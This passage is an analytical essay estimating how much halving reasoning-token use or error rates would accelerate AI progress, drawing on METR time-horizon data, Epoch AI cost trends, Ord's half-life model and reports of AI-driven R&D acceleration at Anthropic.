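Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If prices fall by a factor F each year, the time they take to halve is

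months = 12 × ln 2 / ln F

which gives 5.2 months for F = 5 and 3.6 months for F = 10. Halving a model's token use is therefore worth about four or five months of the usual price decline. This assumes that the bill is proportional to the number of tokens and that accuracy stays the same.

The result depends heavily on which price trend one uses:

| Price trend in Gundlach and colleagues' data | Fall per year | Value of one halving |
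|---|---|---|
| Models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores | 31-fold | 2.4 months |
| Best-value models, fast estimate | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Best-value models, slow estimate | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Better algorithms only | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Models with the lowest GPQA-Diamond scores | 1.7-fold | 15.7 months |

The fourth row leaves out cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. It is arguably the fairest comparison, because shorter reasoning is an improvement in algorithms, but it is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the corresponding figure for GPQA-Diamond as 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, so a halving could equal anywhere from 4 to 19 months of progress.

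An older Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but it measured only the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues also account for the number of tokens used, which is higher for newer models.

Their trend therefore already includes any savings from shorter reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. That is three halvings in eight months, although the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive. Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Epoch. Another halving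 may therefore just continue the existing trend.

To speed up the trend, developers would have to find additional savings every year. Halving once more each year would turn a 5-fold decline into a 10-fold one. But they can't keep halving for long on the same tasks, because only about half of the text in open models' chains of thought seems unnecessary, and some problems require a minimum number of steps.

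### What halving the error rate is worth

Errors affect how long a task a model can finish. Kwa, Barnes and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was around 50 minutes, and models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why models fail on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, as measured by the time a human would take. One can also count in steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, then n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the horizon:

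n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

With p = 0.99 the horizon is 69 steps, and with p = 0.995 it is 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

The time a fix would save depends on how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is already growing. Understanding AI gives METR's estimates of that length as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The doubling time is 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, and 3.4 months from o1 onwards. If halving the error rate doubles the task length, a developer who does it gets a one-time gain of about four months.

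A fix for long inputs removes only the errors that long inputs cause, so its value depends on how large a share of the total they make up:

| Share of errors removed | Horizon grows by a factor of | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.6 months |
| 33% | 1.5 | 2.3 months |
| 50% | 2 | 4 months |
| 90% | 10 | 13 months |

The share of errors caused by irrelevant text is unknown for METR's tasks. In Hayashi and Shin's test with long conversation histories, irrelevant text accounted for about a third of Claude Opus 5.5's errors. If it also caused about a third of the errors at each step of a long task, eliminating those errors would be equivalent to a little over two months of progress.

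### If errors become more frequent as the context fills

Ord's model leaves out context rot, because it assumes that the thousandth step is as safe as the first. Now let the error rate rise with the number of steps so far, so that it doubles by step 100, triples by step 200 and so on:

| Error rate at the first step | Horizon if the rate stays constant | Horizon if the rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 138 steps | about 94 steps |
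| 0.05% | 1,386 steps | about 440 steps |
| 0.005% | 13,863 steps | about 1,570 steps |

If the error rate stays constant during a task, cutting it tenfold makes the horizon ten times as long. If the error rate rises during the task, the first tenfold cut in the initial rate lengthens the horizon 4.6-fold and the second 3.6-fold. In the long run, each halving of the initial rate multiplies the horizon by √2. If developers kept reducing the initial rate at the same pace, horizons would therefore double half as often as they would with a constant error rate.

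In that situation, stopping the rise would speed up progress as well as produce a one-time gain. It would also help better models more, since it lengthens the horizon by about half in the first row and almost ninefold in the last.

METR's data, however, suggest that failures become rarer as a task goes on. Ord withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. In that curve, the chance of failing by time t rises with t^k. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, a higher k means failures become more frequent during a task, and a lower k means they become rarer. Every model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. The value barely changed as models improved over the years, so nearly all of the progress came from a lower failure rate throughout the task.

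If k is 0.6, halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/k), or about 3.2. That equals nearly seven months of progress instead of four.

The result doesn't rule out context rot. As Ord pointed out in his first paper, tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Models fail the harder ones early, so the attempts still running after several hours are mostly on easier tasks, and the average failure rate falls even if it is constant or rising within each task. But if models failed mainly because their context was filling up, k would probably be higher and would probably have risen as models took on longer tasks.

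The choice of curve greatly changes the estimated horizon for very reliable work. An agent with a 12-hour horizon could complete tasks of about 10 minutes with 99% success under the constant-rate model, but only tasks of about 40 seconds under Hamilton's curve with k at 0.6. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as his. Much useful work requires 99% reliability, but Ord considers horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

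### What the overall trends can show

The advertised size of the context window was evidently not the main constraint on METR's tasks, because time horizons kept growing after windows stopped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was a current model, with a million-token window, Epoch AI estimated in an essay on very long contexts that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, windows would have reached 30 million tokens a year later, but in late 2026 Anthropic still listed a million for its newer models. Meanwhile, time horizons quadrupled between August 2025 and February 2026. Better use of the same window and more widespread compaction may have helped, so we can infer little from this about context rot itself.

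METR can no longer measure the trend in time horizons well, which leaves no dependable figure for the second half of 2026. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

Even a perfectly measured trend would not show how fast models would have improved without the two problems. Developers have been working on context handling and concise reasoning all along, so the trend reflects both their successes and the slowdown from the problems that remain. If these problems lengthened the doubling time from three months to four, growth would still be a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and only the slower line could be measured. Even if progress accelerated, it might have accelerated more without them.

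Experiments that change one thing at a time can separate the causes, as when better memory raised scores on ARC-AGI-3. But a single comparison measures only a one-time gain. To detect an effect on the rate of progress, researchers would have to test several generations of models with and without the fix and see whether the gap widens. Results from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come close to such a test, but the two models were tested on different sets of games, and Astra's near-perfect scores left no room for a larger gap.

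### Anthropic's faster pace in 2026

The best evidence on the current pace comes from inside one company. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

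METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae also reports two caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

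Even here, it is difficult to tell a one-time jump in progress from a faster rate. Mowshowitz concedes that the publicly released models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate before and after. The argument for a faster rate depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and saw no significant ones that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, since its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR would probably have noticed if long contexts or overthinking were close to halting progress at Anthropic, but it could much more easily have missed a problem that slows research by a fifth.

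On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

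A one-time gain in capability may save only a fixed amount of time, even if models speed up the research that produces their successors. Suppose the pace of research depends only on how capable the current models are, and a fix gives developers in January the models they would otherwise have had in May. Every later model then also arrives four months early, although the gap in ability keeps widening because progress is accelerating. The time saved may even shrink, because research also depends on new data centres, which a better model in January would not bring forward by much.

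### Longer training runs and learning on the job

To increase the rate of progress, a fix would have to give developers a way of improving models that they can keep extending. Epoch's essay on very long contexts describes two such ways.

Fixing these limits could allow reinforcement learning on longer tasks. For example, it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and a model can only practise such tasks if it can follow its own work for that long. Most attempts at these tasks fail, so developers also need many attempts to get a few successes for the model to learn from. Long contexts also help with checking, because a model that judges a long piece of work has to read it and often reason about it at length.

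Longer contexts could also let models learn on the job. A deployed model doesn't normally retain what it learned from yesterday's mistakes, but it could look back at them if its context held months of work. At two screenshots a second and 250 tokens each, as Epoch assumes, a million tokens cover about half an hour of computer use, 10 million about six hours and 10 billion about eight months. Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch estimates that the words a person reads and thinks in a day come to about 100,000 tokens, so 40 million tokens could hold roughly a year. The model could also use idle time to condense this record into better notes.

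This is expensive because it takes so much memory. By Singh's formula, Llama-3-70B would need about 13 terabytes of cache for a year of text (40 million tokens), which would fill the memory of 164 H100 chips. At the rate Rizwan and colleagues estimate for Kimi K3, the same text would need about one terabyte, or the memory of 12 chips. New attention designs have therefore made it possible for a single large server to hold a year of text, if a customer is willing to pay for it, but eight months of screenshots would still fill the memory of about 3,000 chips.

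The model would also have to use such a record well. Epoch points to Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business and sometimes start losing large sums long before their context windows are full. The state-tracking failures that Yen and colleagues found at 512,000 tokens are also a bad sign, because a year of work consists largely of things that changed.

If Belcak and colleagues are right that models can do without long contexts, developers could rely on recaps and files instead. But a recap is much better at recording what remains to be done than at passing on experience from the work already done. Epoch acknowledges this weakness of text summaries and suggests storing experience in a trained KV cache instead.

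*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, presents latent reasoning as the fix. In March 2027, a fictional company finds a way to let models pass vectors from one reasoning step to the next and store them as memory, called "neuralese recurrence and memory" in the scenario. This is one of several breakthroughs that help the company speed up its research severalfold.

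The published evidence for this step was still thin in late 2026, since Coconut and similar methods had shown modest results in small models. Yet Mowshowitz notes that the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. As far as outsiders can tell, leading models still reason in text, so research has accelerated without the breakthrough the scenario assumed. Latent reasoning might accelerate research further, but *AI 2027* is no longer a reason to think progress depends on it.

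### Slower experiments and scarce memory

Longer reasoning slows research. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in an interview quoted by Epoch that experiments become much harder to repeat and refine when a model takes three hours to respond. He considers this perhaps "the strongest case for long timelines". A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but it has to see the results before it can plan the next round. It can complete about 2,900 rounds in a year if each run takes three hours, but only 17 if each takes three weeks.

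Shorter reasoning could speed up progress. If generating text takes up most of each run, halving the text allows almost twice as many rounds a year, and each round builds on the one before. But the advantage disappears as tasks get longer. If run times double along with the time horizon, they return to their old length after four months.

A faster model also speeds up only part of the work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress only doubled. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but both figures could be right. If models make 55% of the work 12 times faster and don't change the rest, all of the work together takes about half as long. Even if models did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would rise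 only from 2 times to 2.2 times.

Chip supply is another constraint, and long contexts make it worse. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power if current trends continue, particularly for the long-context work that agents do. In *The finances of AI*, it estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models at the same time. Where caches take up most of that memory, halving each agent's context would allow nearly twice as many agents. During a shortage, a more efficient model could therefore matter more than its effect on prices suggests.

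Developers can also decide to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announcing that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Six weeks is about a third of the recent doubling time, or more than half the time Anthropic might gain by removing a third of its models' errors. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either date.

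Forecasts that extend current trends don't account separately for context rot or overthinking. For example, Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. Such a forecast doesn't require a fix for either problem beyond the steady improvements already in the data, but it assumes that neither gets harder as tasks get longer.

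### Whether rising inference costs cancel the gains

Ord sees a different obstacle in the cost of running models. According to Epoch's summary, he thinks reinforcement learning improves models mostly by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once, but longer outputs raise the cost of every run.

His numbers come from OpenAI's charts for o1. Using a hundred times more computation per answer raised the AIME score from around 20% to around 80%. Using a hundred times more for reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to around 66%, roughly half the gain. By this reckoning, matching the first gain through training alone would take 10,000 times the training computation.

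The same chart gives a rough estimate of the gain from removing waste. If a 100-fold increase adds 60 points, a doubling adds about 9. A model that wastes half of its tokens could therefore make a one-time gain of about 9 points by putting those tokens to good use.

Epoch replies that the 10,000-fold figure relies on a few points from a chart without numbers on one axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns since. Its main objection is that the cost of a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In its most optimistic example, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch adds that this decline may slow, since very small models seem brittle and seem to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

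Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score was falling, while the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. People who always want the best model therefore pay more, even though last year's level of ability has become much cheaper.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from Redwood Research, separates two possible causes of that rise. Models may need more computation for the same task, or they may be completing larger tasks, which take more work. Redwood Research estimates that current models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as tasks have grown longer. If so, bills are rising mostly because tasks are larger. Halving token use would lower the share to 1.5%, which would seldom decide whether a company automates a task. At a 50%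 success rate, the cost of checking the work and repairing failures probably matters more.

Larger tasks can't explain everything, though. The questions in GPQA-Diamond stay the same, and Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on it improved only about half as fast at a constant price, so about half of the progress went together with higher spending. Higher spending explained much less of the progress on AIME and on the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Ord's concern therefore seems justified for some kinds of question, but not for the software work that dominates METR's tasks.

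### Doubts about the whole approach

Some critics expect language models to fall short even if developers fix both problems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 article in the French magazine *Alliancy*. He argues that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world behaves, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions and plan. He wants to train such models largely on video and other sensory data.

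LeCun has also given a mathematical argument in talks since 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The half-life model uses the same formula and depends on the same assumptions. The formula implies that any fixed error rate limits the length of the tasks a model can complete, but error rates have fallen. METR's horizon grew 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Models also notice and correct some of their mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

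His argument about world models doesn't depend on this formula, and the trends can't refute it. Epoch notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have focused their training. Controlling a robot that has to handle unfamiliar objects is a very different test, and if LeCun is right, a model that could use ten million tokens flawlessly would still lack what it needs to pass.

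Other sceptics have changed their minds about what current systems can do. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Ordinary improvements to the models and the software around them had made the agents useful enough for his own work, without any breakthrough in long contexts or concise reasoning.
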